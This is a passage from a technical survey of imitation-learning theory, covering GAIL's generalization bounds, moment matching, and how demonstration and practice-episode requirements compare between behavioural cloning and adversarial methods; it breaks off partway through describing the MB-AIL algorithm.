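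The same problem arises when imitating a driver. No two trips contain exactly the same position, speed and steering angle, so a discriminator with unlimited flexibility could memorize every recorded state-action pair and label it correctly. Even a perfect copy of the driver would then appear as different from the driver as possible. Conversely, a generator that only reproduces its training examples has zero divergence from them, although it may be far from the distribution they came from.

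Real discriminators are less flexible than this. Arora and colleagues therefore studied the neural network distance, which takes the maximum only over the functions that a particular network can compute. If F is the set of those functions, then

d_F(ρ_E, ρ_L) = max over f in F of E_E[f(s,a)] − E_L[f(s,a)],

where E_E and E_L are averages over the expert's and the learner's state-action pairs. Samples do give a good estimate of this distance. To estimate it to within ε, one needs a number of samples roughly proportional to p/ε², where p is the number of parameters in the network. A network of limited size can compute only so many substantially different functions, so with enough samples the estimates are accurate for all of them at once.

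Xu and colleagues analyse GAIL as if it minimized this distance, which is a simplification, since GAIL's objective contains logarithms. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of functions in F, plus a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ,

imitation gap ≤ ‖r‖/(1−γ) × [policy-class error + discriminator complexity + 12Δ√(log(2/δ)/m) + ε̂].

The policy-class error is the smallest distance between the recordings and any policy available to the learner. The discriminator complexity measures how well the functions in F can fit random labels on m state-action pairs, since a set that fits noise well will also find spurious differences between the expert and the learner. Δ is the largest output of any function in F, and ε̂ is how far training stopped short of the best available policy. Whether training can make ε̂ small is a separate problem. The factor ‖r‖, which Xu and colleagues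 call the compatible coefficient, is the smallest total weight on functions in F needed to reproduce the true reward.

For the 1,000-decision driver, with δ = 0.05 and both Δ and ‖r‖ equal to 1, reducing the 1/√m term alone to 50 points requires about 212,000 state-action pairs. That would be 212 trips if every decision were an independent sample, as the theorem assumes.

In *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) allow for the dependence between decisions on the same trip. They use the R-distance, the largest difference in average reward per decision between two policies over all rewards in a set R. When R contains the functions a network can compute, this is the neural network distance. They show that the R-distance between the expert and the learner exceeds the smallest achievable value by an amount that shrinks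 as 1/√(nT/ζ), where n is the number of demonstrations, T is their length and ζ reflects how long the expert's past continues to matter. If ζ were 50, a hundred trips of 1,000 decisions would count as about 2,000 independent samples instead of 100,000.

The proof cuts each demonstration into blocks and separates the odd-numbered blocks from the even-numbered ones. Any two odd-numbered blocks have at least one whole block between them, so the proof can treat them as nearly independent. This works only if the influence of the past fades exponentially fast. The assumption fails for a driver who hurries throughout one trip and dawdles throughout the next.

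### How large the discriminator should be

A smaller set of discriminators has a lower complexity term, so fewer samples are enough. But reproducing the true reward with a smaller set may require larger weights, which increases ‖r‖, or may be impossible. In the extreme case, where each discriminator gives the same output for all state-action pairs, the neural network distance is zero for every learner, however badly it performs.

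Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) show in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* that a set of discriminators can detect every difference between two distributions if weighted sums of its members can approximate any bounded continuous function. Even networks with a single neuron can satisfy this condition. The distance measured with such a set is zero only if the distributions are identical. In practice the distance is never exactly zero, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it can be very small even for distributions that differ greatly by standard measures. Adding discriminators to the set never reduces the distance, and can make the same difference easier to detect.

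Even a large discriminator can fail to detect missing behaviour. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) summarizes a result of Arora and colleagues that a network with p parameters cannot distinguish a distribution from some imitation that contains only about p/ε² different points. With 10,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, this is about a million points, ignoring constants and logarithms. In driving, the equivalent would be a learner that always repeats one of a fixed collection of trips. If the collection is large enough, the discriminator may not detect that it contains no trip on which the driver makes way for an ambulance.

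Xu and colleagues tested the trade-off by adding a gradient penalty to GAIL's discriminator. The penalty discourages outputs that change sharply between similar state-action pairs, which in effect shrinks the set of discriminators. On simulated robots, moderate penalties (weights of 0.1 or 1) worked better than no penalty or a weight of 10, as the theory suggests. The theory also favours discriminators with fewer layers, but Xu and colleagues found no significant difference when they removed layers. The bound therefore helps explain why the discriminator's size matters, but is of little use for choosing a particular network.

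### Matching moments

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) fits behavioural cloning, GAIL and DAgger into one framework. A moment is the expected value of some function of a policy's behaviour, such as average speed. The learner tries to match the expert's moments, while a discriminator searches for the function on which learner and expert differ most. The methods differ in which functions they compare and whose states they use.

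GAIL compares rewards, which are functions of a single state-action pair, on the learner's trips. Cloning and DAgger instead correspond to comparing action-values, where Q(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. For cloning, that policy is the learner's and the states come from the expert's recordings, while for DAgger the policy is the expert's and the states come from the learner's trips.

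| What the learner matches | Example | Practice needed | Expert needed during training | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards on the learner's trips | GAIL | yes | no | order εH |
| Action-values in the expert's states | behavioural cloning | no | no | order εH² |
| Action-values in the learner's states | DAgger | yes | yes | order εμH |

Here ε is the average mismatch per decision, after scaling the functions to a common size, and μ measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. Cloning has an extra factor of H because an action-value includes all the later rewards and can be as large as H, while a single reward is at most 1. The bounds don't depend on the number of states, so they also apply to continuous tasks such as steering.

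Swamy and colleagues use an example to show that the quadratic growth is unavoidable for cloning. In it, a single mistake sends the learner over a cliff for the rest of the episode. Suppose an episode has 1,000 decisions, the expert never falls, and the learner steps off at the first decision in 10% of episodes. In the expert's states, the learner errs with probability 0.1 at the first decision and never at the other 999, so its average mismatch is 0.0001. A discriminator that compares rewards on the learner's own episodes also counts the time at the bottom of the cliff, so it measures a mismatch of about 0.1. The learner's loss of about 100 points equals the cloning mismatch times the square of the episode length (0.0001 × 1,000²), or the discriminator's mismatch times the length (0.1 × 1,000). Reward matching has the better bound because its measure of error already includes the consequences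 of the mistake.

The recoverability constant μ is an upper limit on how much one action, in any state, can change the total reward the expert would go on to earn. It is roughly the number of decisions the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake. If the expert can steer back from the verge in a few decisions, μ is small and DAgger's bound grows linearly with the horizon H. At the cliff, μ is about H, so the bound is quadratic again.

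Recoverability also depends on the rewards. A car that brushes against a hedge loses a few points if the reward depends only on its position, but it loses points at every remaining decision if the reward penalizes driving with scratched paint.

When mistakes are permanent, the loss can still grow with the square of the trip's length, even with practice and expert labels. Suppose the learner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going over the cliff at each decision. On a trip of 1,000 decisions, it falls about 10% of the time, and each fall loses about half the trip, so the average loss is nearly 50 points. Doubling the trip's length roughly doubles both the chance of falling and the loss from each fall, which makes the average loss about four times as large. For the loss to grow only linearly with the trip's length H, the learner's error rate must shrink in proportion to 1/H, which Swamy and colleagues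 note can be difficult in practice.

Reward matching also poses a harder search problem. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a tree in which each action leads to a new branch. With two actions and 20 decisions, a learner that matches rewards may have to search over about a million complete paths. A learner that matches action-values along the expert's path considers two actions at each of the 20 decisions, or 40 options in total.

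### What the bound covers

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a short version of the guarantee. Let Δ_N be the largest error that the N demonstrations make in estimating the expert's total reward, over all rewards in the reward class. If the true reward is in the class and the learner matches the demonstrations as closely as any policy can, the imitation gap is at most 2Δ_N. (Their version adds a term for entropy, which disappears if training uses no entropy bonus.)

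The proof requires only that the learner could have chosen the expert's policy. That policy differs from the demonstrations by at most Δ_N under any reward in the class. The learner's policy matches the demonstrations at least as well, so it also differs from them by at most Δ_N. Since the demonstrations may differ from the expert's policy by another Δ_N, the learner differs from the expert by at most 2Δ_N. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the same maximum over the reward class in its bound.

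For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Δ_N shrinks as 1/√N. Its size depends mainly on how much the expert's feature totals vary from trip to trip, so a driver whose trips are all alike needs fewer recordings. Faster rates are possible when the gap includes penalties on the reward and the policy. For this modified gap, *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves an error of order 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes.

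The guarantee does not require the learner to reproduce the expert's trips in every detail, which can be an advantage. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues that, in some continuous control problems, the errors of a broad group of offline methods, including cloning, can grow exponentially with the horizon. Matching a suitable reward class avoids this growth, provided the true reward is in the class.

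The theorem guarantees nothing for rewards outside the class. If the discriminator's inputs leave out the headlight switch, a learner that never turns on the headlights can have a gap of zero under every reward in the class. Under a reward that requires headlights after dark, the same learner would lose every point on every night trip.

Demonstrations record states and actions but not rewards, so they cannot show whether the true reward is in the class. Allowing every bounded function as a reward would avoid this question, but the distance to minimize would then be total variation, which, like the Jensen-Shannon divergence, fails on finite samples of continuous states.

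## How many demonstrations are needed, compared with plain cloning

The linear and quadratic bounds take the learner's error as given. They don't show how many demonstrations the learner needs to reach that error, or whether adversarial training needs fewer than cloning. An upper bound on N shows that some method succeeds with that many demonstrations, while a lower bound shows that every method fails on some task if it has fewer than that bound.

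### Finite sets of states

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, found both bounds for tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, where each decision earns between 0 and 1. The expert may follow a different rule at each step of the episode. If the learner doesn't know how the environment responds to actions, the worst-case gap is of order |S|H²/N. No method can improve on this order in general, and cloning already achieves it when the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state at a given step.

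A clone can copy the expert in any state that some demonstration visited at the same step, but in other states it has no expert action to copy. The chance of landing in an unvisited state is at most about |S|/N at each step. Substituting this for the error rate ε in Ross and Bagnell's bound, which is of order εH², gives the formula |S|H²/N.

With 1,000 states, 100 decisions and a target gap of 1 point out of 100, the formula gives about 10 million demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms.

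The lower bound uses a task with many rare states, each appearing with probability about 1/N at each step. N demonstrations will therefore miss any particular rare state at a given step more than a third of the time. Querying the expert doesn't help, because a learner that practises for N episodes and asks about every state it reaches will miss the rare states about as often, so the same bound applies to DAgger.

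The lower bound is stronger than Ross and Bagnell's, which did not include the number of demonstrations, N. In their example, cloning copies the expert perfectly after a single demonstration.

### When the learner knows the dynamics

The number of demonstrations needed changes if the learner knows the dynamics, that is, the probability of each next state after each action. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm for this case called MIMIC-MD. It copies the expert in states where the recordings show what the expert did. In the remaining states, it chooses actions so that its overall state-action frequencies come as close as possible to an estimate of the expert's.

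Knowing the dynamics improves the estimate of the expert's behaviour, because the learner can simulate any number of the expert's trips that stay in states where the expert's action is on record. It needs the real demonstrations only to estimate how often the expert takes each action in each state on the other trips. With a million demonstrations in the example, at most about 10% of trips reach an unrecorded state by the last step, so sampling noise affects only that tenth. The resulting gap is of order |S|H^(3/2)/N, which reduces the requirement from 10 million demonstrations to about 1 million.

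Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, showed that the exponent 3/2 is the best possible, even with only three states. In their example, the expert reaches a crossroads with probability 1/N at each step, and its choice there can differ from step to step. N demonstrations leave a constant fraction of these choices unseen. They act like H independent coin tosses, each worth 1/N, so the uncertainty about where the expert ends up grows as √H/N. Because the expert keeps earning or losing points at its destination, this uncertainty adds up to H^(3/2)/N over the episode.

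GAIL does not use the better estimate. It matches the frequencies in the recordings as they stand, and for this plain matching the standard bound is H√(|S|/N). The bound has only one factor of H, but it shrinks as 1/√N where cloning's shrinks as 1/N. Which method has the better bound therefore depends on the accuracy one wants:

| Target gap (out of 100 points) | Cloning | Plain matching, known dynamics | MIMIC-MD, known dynamics |
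|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁶ | 10⁵ | 10⁵ |
| 1 | 10⁷ | 10⁷ | 10⁶ |
| 0.1 | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 10⁷ |

These figures are orders of magnitude for 1,000 states and 100 decisions. On these bounds, plain matching needs fewer demonstrations than cloning only when the permitted gap is larger than about one point, so GAIL is at a disadvantage when the copy must be precise.

### Guidance from later steps

Adversarial methods often do far better in experiments than the H√(|S|/N) bound suggests, sometimes with a single demonstration, when the bound is too large to be informative. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, explained this for tasks in which the learner can't recover from a mistake. In a good state, the expert's action keeps the learner among the good states and can lead to any of them, while every other action leads to a bad state.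 The learner can never return from a bad state to a good one, and all rewards in bad states are zero. A walking robot that falls over is roughly in this position, as is a player who loses the ball in some Atari games.

The learner minimizes the total variation distance between its state-action frequencies and the recorded ones, summed over all steps. The analysis assumes that the learner knows the dynamics or has estimated them accurately through practice.

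In an example task with two decisions, each trip starts on road A or road B with equal probability. The right action leads to either road with equal probability, and the wrong one leads into a ditch. The two demonstrations both start on road A by chance, then one stays on A and the other moves to B.

The demonstrations don't show what to do on road B at the first decision, so the clone picks an action at random. Half of its trips start on road B and half of those picks are wrong, so a quarter of its trips end in the ditch. Each of those trips loses both points, so the gap is 0.5.

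Let β be the probability that the matching learner takes the right action on road B at the first decision. β doesn't affect the mismatch at that decision, because no demonstration started on B and every action there differs equally from the recordings. At the second decision, the learner is in the ditch, where the expert never is, with probability (1−β)/2, and its probability of being on one of the two roads is too low by the same amount. The mismatch over both decisions is 2 − β, which is smallest when β = 1. The learner therefore takes the right action in a state for which it has no recording, because the wrong action would put it somewhere the expert never goes.

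The same reasoning applies to every step except the last, because no step follows it. In tasks of this class, the gap is therefore of order min{1, √(|S|/N)} regardless of the horizon. The task that Rajaraman and colleagues used to prove their lower bound for cloning belongs to this class. With 1,000 states and 100 decisions, cloning may need 10 million demonstrations to reduce the gap to about 1, while matching can do so with one demonstration. Cloning's bound becomes smaller than matching's only beyond |S|H⁴ demonstrations, or 100 billion in this example.

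Xu and colleagues tested this on a task with 19 good states, one bad state and 1,000 decisions. With one demonstration, cloning lost 998.9 of the 1,000 points and matching lost 0.7. When they varied the horizon from 100 to 2,000, the loss from matching stayed at about 0.7. The recordings were a very poor estimate of the expert's frequencies, with absolute differences totalling 1,895 out of a possible 2,000. Bounds based on this estimation error, including the standard ones, are therefore far too loose to predict such a small loss from matching.

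The pattern was similar on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with one demonstration. Over 1,000 decisions, cloning fell short of the expert by 2,543 points and matching by 33. Over 100 decisions, cloning fell short by 3 points and matching by 16, but that difference was about as large as the spread between runs. The advantage of matching on this task appears only as episodes get longer.

Xu and colleagues also describe a class of tasks without such guidance, in which the learner stays in its starting state whatever it does and earns a point whenever it takes the expert's action. Suppose that trips start in state A or B with equal probability, but that 4 of the 10 demonstrations start in A and 6 in B. A learner that always takes the right action has a mismatch of 0.2, because it is in A half the time and the demonstrations are in A only 40% of the time. A learner that takes the wrong action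 on 20% of its visits to A also has a mismatch of 0.2. Total variation matching therefore rates these two learners equally, although the second loses a tenth of the available points.

Plain cloning avoids this problem because it copies the right action, which the demonstrations show in both states. For the matching learner, the worst-case gap in these tasks is of order H√(|S|/N), so it grows in proportion to the horizon H. Matching frequencies helps when a mistake later leads to the wrong state. Otherwise, the learner can reproduce chance variation in the demonstrations as if it were part of the expert's behaviour.

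### Cloning a whole trip

Cloning did so badly in the 19-state test partly because the clone learned a separate rule for each of the 1,000 steps. It could not use what it saw in a state at step 17 to choose an action in the same state at step 18. The expert's action did not change from step to step, so a clone with a single rule could have learned it from one demonstration that passed through all 19 states. Real learners usually have a single rule, because one neural network chooses the action at every step.

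Foster and colleagues showed how much difference this makes. They analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which chooses the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, by minimizing the sum of log(1/π(a|s)) over all recorded decisions. Most language models train on this loss. Suppose that the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's, that the expert is deterministic, and that the total reward of a trip lies between 0 and R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

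imitation gap ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / N.

The horizon H does not appear explicitly in this formula, but R can depend on it. If each decision can earn a point, R = H and the bound grows linearly with the horizon, as the bounds for adversarial methods do. If the only reward is one point for reaching the goal, R = 1 and the bound doesn't grow with the horizon.

The older analysis took two steps, each of which can be tight on its own, but their worst cases don't occur together. First, the share of decisions on which the clone errs is of order log|Π|/N. Second, the resulting loss in performance can be H² times that share. If a clone errs on one decision in 1,000 and the errors are scattered evenly, nearly two thirds of trips of 1,000 decisions contain an error, so a handful of recordings is enough to reveal the problem. Errors concentrated in a few trips are harder to detect, but they affect only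 those trips.

The proof therefore uses the probability that the clone and the expert disagree anywhere on a trip. If they drive identical cars under identical conditions, they are in the same states until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whether one follows the expert's trip or the clone's. Recordings of the expert's trips are enough to estimate it, without knowing what the clone would do on the roadside verge. A trip with a disagreement loses at most R points, so the gap is at most R times this probability.

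With 1,000 states, two actions, one rule for all steps, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 560,000 demonstrations for a gap of 1, constants included. If the rule can change at every step, log|Π| is 100 times larger and the quadratic dependence on H returns, in agreement with Rajaraman and colleagues. (MIMIC-MD's figure of 1 million also allows for a rule that changes at every step, so it doesn't show that MIMIC-MD is worse than cloning on the same problem.)

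Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order H/N that holds even when there are only two candidate policies and the learner knows the dynamics and can query the expert. Under these assumptions, therefore, no adversarial method can improve on log-loss cloning across all tasks. An adversarial method can still do better on particular kinds of task, such as those where mistakes are fatal.

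### Recoverability and imperfect models

DAgger benefits when the recoverability constant μ is small, where μ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert then takes over. Its bound is of order μH log|Π|/N, compared with H log|Π|/N for log-loss cloning when each decision can earn one point. With a shared rule, DAgger therefore has the better bound only if μ is well below 1, meaning that a wrong action loses less than a single decision can earn. When each step has its own rule, cloning's bound is quadratic in H and DAgger's is of order μH, so recoverability matters a great deal. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) shows that a version of DAgger with labels for whole trips has a guarantee no worse than cloning's, even when mistakes are permanent.

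All this assumes that Π includes the expert's policy. If it does not, some error ε remains however large N is, and the old difficulties return. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives three small tasks in which the loss depends on how quickly the learner can recover:

| Time the expert needs to recover | Cloning | FAIL | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| one step | order εH² | order εH | order εH |
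| k steps | order εH² | order εH² | order εkH |
| no recovery possible | order εH² | order εH² | order εH² |

FAIL matches the expert's distribution of states one step at a time. In these tasks, matching does better than cloning only when the learner can recover from a mistake immediately.

For log-loss cloning, Foster and colleagues still get a horizon-free bound when misfit is measured strictly, by comparing the probabilities of whole trips. Under weaker measures, the remaining error can be multiplied by H. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) suggests that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to do substantially better than this in the worst case. A model of a human will nearly always have some misfit, so the horizon-free bound is an ideal case for human imitation.

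### Testing the horizon

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on four tasks, varying the number of decisions per episode and scaling the rewards so that the expert scored at most 1. When they increased the number of decisions from 50 to 500, the gap stayed about the same on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and shrank slightly on the Atari game Beamrider, probably because longer episodes also contain more recorded decisions.

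The gap did grow on the other two tasks. It grew slightly in a driving game in which a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles. It grew clearly with the length of the answer when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's rule, which is harder to represent when there are more brackets to close. They show that the weights of the expert network grow with the horizon, much more for brackets than for driving. This is indirect evidence, but it fits the theory, in which log|Π| has to increase when the task gets harder.

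These tests favour cloning because the clone had the same architecture as the expert, which made an exact copy possible, and because the researchers removed the randomness from the expert's actions on Walker2d and Beamrider. They also used many more demonstrations than Xu and colleagues did on Hopper, up to 500 in one case. The two sets of results are compatible, since a clone that has not learned the expert's rule from one demonstration makes mistakes that show in long episodes, but after hundreds it has learned the rule well enough that episode length makes little difference.

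### Experts who vary

People are not deterministic. The same driver will take the same bend slightly differently on two mornings, and may turn left at a junction on one day and right on the next. For such stochastic experts, Foster and colleagues prove that the gap under log-loss cloning is at most of order

√(σ² log|Π| / N) + R log|Π| / N,

up to logarithmic factors. Here σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the total reward. It adds up, over the whole trip, the average squared difference between the reward to be expected before each choice and after it. It is zero for a deterministic expert and never exceeds R².

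For large N the first term dominates, so N has to grow as 1/ε², instead of 1/ε as for a deterministic expert. Cutting the permitted gap from 50 points to 5 then takes a hundred times as many demonstrations instead of ten times as many. No method can improve on this rate for every task, because Foster and colleagues construct tasks in which any learner, even one that can query the expert, has a gap of at least order σ/√N with a probability of at least 1/8.

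That seems to contradict Rajaraman and colleagues, who proved a gap of order |S|H²/N, up to a logarithmic factor, for stochastic experts too. But their result concerns the average gap over many possible sets of recordings, and some of the individual gaps are negative.

If the expert turns left at a fork 80% of the time, and the left road is worth 1,000 points and the right road nothing, a clone copies the frequency of left turns in the recordings. With 100 demonstrations, that frequency is typically off by about 4 percentage points, or 40 points of reward. The clone beats the expert if it turns left too often and falls short if it turns left too seldom. Over many sets of recordings these errors cancel, so the average gap is zero. But a single clone has just one of these errors, and making the typical error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. A guarantee that holds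 with probability 1 − δ has to allow for this error, so the 1/ε² rate applies. Foster and colleagues add that even the result for the average gap depends on having a small, finite number of states and actions, and probably doesn't extend to other classes of policy.

How many extra demonstrations the expert's randomness requires depends on which choices vary. Foster and colleagues define a second version of the recoverability constant, which counts actions that turn out better than the expert's usual choice as well as those that turn out worse. If this constant is at most 1, meaning that no single choice changes the expected total by more than 1 point, σ² is at most H. For a trip of 1,000 decisions, that limit is 1,000, compared with 1 million in the worst case. Copying a driver who wobbles within the lane therefore takes far fewer demonstrations than copying one who sometimes takes a different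 road, provided that the wobbles do no lasting good or harm.

### Continuous actions

The argument for log-loss cloning relies on counting the trips on which the clone differs from the expert at any point. If the action is a steering angle, every trip counts, because the clone's angle will always be off by some fraction of a degree. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple case in which a learner can use n examples to estimate the expert's action to within about 1/n, but has zero probability of matching it exactly. In such cases, the bound of Foster and colleagues and the older one of Ross and Bagnell are both useless for a deterministic expert.

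The exponential growth of errors that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite can occur even in systems that look easy to control. In the main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues, the expert and the environment are smooth and deterministic, and small disturbances die away quickly with or without the expert's control. The learning method uses only recordings and returns a smooth policy, possibly with random noise that is the same in every state. For any such method, there is a task of this kind in which the loss over H decisions is at least of order 1.05^H times the best achievable error in the expert's own states, up to a ceiling. This factor is about 130 for 100 decisions and about 17,000 for 200.

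The paper explains the idea with a simpler system, which, unlike the one in the theorem, is unstable without control. Let x be a car's distance from the centre line. At each step x becomes ρx + u in one type of car and −ρx + u in another, where u is the steering correction and ρ is slightly more than 1. The expert knows which type it is driving and stays on the centre line, where x = 0, so the recordings look the same for both. The learner starts slightly off the line and has to choose a correction, say u = kx. Its error is then multiplied at every step by k + ρ in the first type and k − ρ in the second. For any k, at least one of these is larger than 1 in size, so the error keeps growing in at least one type of car.

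A few moments of practice would reveal which car it is. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, a learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the car stable. Their lower bound applies to every method that learns from recordings alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice, but not to GAIL, which practises in the environment. This doesn't prove that GAIL succeeds on these tasks, but practice removes a barrier that a smooth clone can't overcome, however carefully it is fitted to the recordings.

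There are also ways to avoid the result without practice. On Simchowitz and colleagues' simulated version of their hard system, ordinary cloning got worse in use while its error on held-out recordings kept falling, and random actions beat all the learned policies. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise from a random starting point, did better than ordinary cloning, and predicting blocks of four or eight actions improved them further. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the expert's trips are spread widely enough around each state, plain cloning multiplies its error by a factor that grows only in proportion to H. But if the environment can be unstable without control, there are tasks with enough dimensions where no policy learned from recordings alone avoids exponential growth in error.

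These are worst cases. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, Foster and colleagues saw no growth with the horizon. Whether a given task is closer to Walker2d or to the two cars depends on how the environment responds just outside the recorded states, which the recordings don't show.

### What is left of the data advantage

For a human expert, adversarial training can't avoid the 1/ε² rate, but it may reduce the factor multiplying it. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares the known results for rewards that add up to at most 1 per episode. Log-loss cloning needs on the order of σ² log|Π|/ε² demonstrations, and the paper's adversarial algorithm needs on the order of σ² log|R|/ε², where R now stands for the reward class. In this comparison, the adversarial algorithm has an advantage only if describing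 what the expert wants takes fewer parameters than describing what the expert does.

Learning from a class of possible rewards sometimes clearly needs fewer demonstrations than plain cloning. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers questions with many correct answers, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved and written up in millions of ways. A rule for marking answers might be fairly simple, while a model of how one particular student chooses among the correct ones could be enormously complicated. The paper proves that fitting the demonstrations by log-loss can fail when only the reward class R is small. Its own method needs on the order of log|R|/ε demonstrations to reach error ε if the expert's answers are always the best possible, regardless of how many correct answers there are. For a fallible expert, the rate moves towards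 1/ε².

Their method resembles Syed and Schapire's of 2007, and since each answer counts as a single action, it needs no practice in an environment. The saving comes from assuming a small reward class, which doesn't require a trained discriminator. GAIL as published doesn't make that assumption. Its policy and discriminator networks are of similar size, so parameter counts give little reason to think that log|R| is much smaller than log|Π|. For a network with 10,000 32-bit parameters, either quantity can be up to about 220,000, which would put the required number of demonstrations far above the handful that GAIL uses in experiments.

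A more likely explanation for GAIL's results with so few recordings is that it learns how the environment responds to its actions. In tasks where a mistake is fatal, this lets it infer the right action in states where the expert was never recorded. In continuous control, it can show which corrections work. Plain cloning can get this information only from more demonstrations, which may not contain it. Needing fewer demonstrations is useful when the expert's time is scarce and GAIL can practise easily, as in a simulator, but much less useful when it must practise on a public road.

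## What practice in the environment adds, and whether training converges

Most of the bounds for frequency matching assumed that the learner already knew how the environment responds to its actions. GAIL has to learn this through practice. A full guarantee for GAIL therefore states how many demonstrations, N, and practice episodes, K, are together enough to bring the imitation gap below ε. The number of practice episodes a method needs is called its interaction complexity.

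### Why the learner has to explore

Demonstrations show only what happens after the expert's actions. Suppose a learner drifts off the road while driving, which the expert never did. It has braked there before and stopped, but it has never steered back onto the road, so its data doesn't show that steering works. Trying random actions may not reveal this either. If getting back takes ten correct actions in a row, and the learner picks randomly between two actions each time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts.

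The usual remedy in the theory is optimism, which means the learner treats an action with uncertain effects as if it had the best effects that the data still allow. A learner on the verge therefore tries steering back. If that fails, the new data rule out the optimistic guess and the learner tries something else. This can happen only a limited number of times before the data settle how the environment behaves, and the proofs use that limit to bound K.

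*IL-SOAR* (Viel, Viano and Cevher, 2025) describes a version of optimism that works with neural networks. The method trains several critics, which are networks that estimate future cost, on different parts of the practice data. It then uses either the lowest estimate or the average minus a measure of spread. The estimates are similar in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones, so unfamiliar actions get low cost estimates and the learner tries them. Common implementations of GAIL, AIRL and IQ-Learn use a single critic, which Viel and colleagues prove is not enough to ensure optimism even with finitely many states. When they added critics to existing imitation methods on four simulated robots, the methods needed about half as many episodes to reach the same performance.

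### Two players with low regret

Theorists treat adversarial imitation as a repeated game. In round k, one player picks a reward r_k and the other picks a policy π_k. If G(π, r) is the amount by which the expert outscores π under reward r, and r* is the true reward, then over K rounds

Σ G(π_k, r*) = Σ G(π_k, r_k) + Σ [G(π_k, r*) − G(π_k, r_k)].

The sum of G(π_k, r_k) is the learner's total shortfall under the rewards used in each round. The remaining sum is the additional shortfall under the true reward. If the two sums are 200 and 300 points over 100 rounds, the average imitation gap is 5 points.

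A player's regret is how much worse it did in total than if it had made one fixed choice in every round. The policy player is compared with the expert's policy, and the reward player with the best single reward in the class, which does at least as well as r* if r* is in the class. If both regrets grow only as √K over K rounds, the average gap shrinks as 1/√K, so running four times as many rounds halves it.

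Both the learner and the discriminator need low regret. A learner can score well on every reward used in training and still brake badly if none of those rewards penalized bad braking. At the fork, the learner that fully optimized against each discriminator switched between always going left and always going right. It was always responding to the previous reward, so its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

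The guarantee covers the average of the K policies. Using it means picking one of them at random before each trip and following it to the end. Policies from early in training may drive terribly, even when the average gap is small. People who train GAIL normally keep the last policy, which this guarantee doesn't cover.

### How much practice the theorems require

MB-TAIL, introduced by Xu, Li and colleagues in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (2023), is for tasks with finitely many states. It needs a number of demonstrations of the same order as MIMIC-MD, even though only MIMIC-MD is given the dynamics in advance. BRIG, a 2024 algorithm by Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher, assumes that next-state probabilities are linear in d known features.

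Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced OPT-AIL in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*. They describe it as the first provably efficient method for general function classes. OPT-AIL updates the reward with a low-regret method and fits action-values that are consistent with the practice data, with a preference for high values that makes the method optimistic. MB-AIL, by Li and colleagues, instead learns a model of how the environment behaves.

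The table follows Li and colleagues' comparison. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, and scales rewards so that an episode earns at most 1.

| Method | Main assumptions | Demonstrations N | Practice episodes K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MB-TAIL | finite states and actions, deterministic expert | √H·\|S\|/ε | H·\|S\|²·\|A\|/ε² |
| BRIG | dynamics linear in d known features | d/ε² | H²d³/ε² |
| OPT-AIL | general classes of rewards (R) and action-values (Q) | log\|R\|/ε² | H²·d_E·log(\|R\|\|Q\|)/ε² |
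| MB-AIL | general classes of rewards (R) and dynamics (P) that contain the true ones | σ_E²·log\|R\|/ε² | σ²·d_E·log\|P\|/ε² |

Here |A| is the number of actions, and σ² and σ_E² measure how much episode totals vary. The eluder dimension, d_E, measures how long the environment can keep surprising the learner. It is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which the earlier ones never settle what will happen in the next. (OPT-AIL's bound uses a related measure.)

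For a task with 1,000 states, two actions, 100 decisions per episode and ε = 0.01, MB-TAIL's formulas give about 1 million demonstrations and 2 trillion practice episodes. Cloning's bound for the same task was 10 million demonstrations and no practice. By these bounds, MB-TAIL needs 9 million fewer demonstrations, but the added practice is worthwhile only if each episode takes almost no resources to run. The full run of GAIL described earlier used 25 million decisions, compared with 200 trillion in this worst case.

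### Learning the reward and the dynamics separately

MB-AIL starts with a policy that acts at random and a reward of zero. Each round has four steps.

1. Run the current policy for one episode and add it to the practice data.
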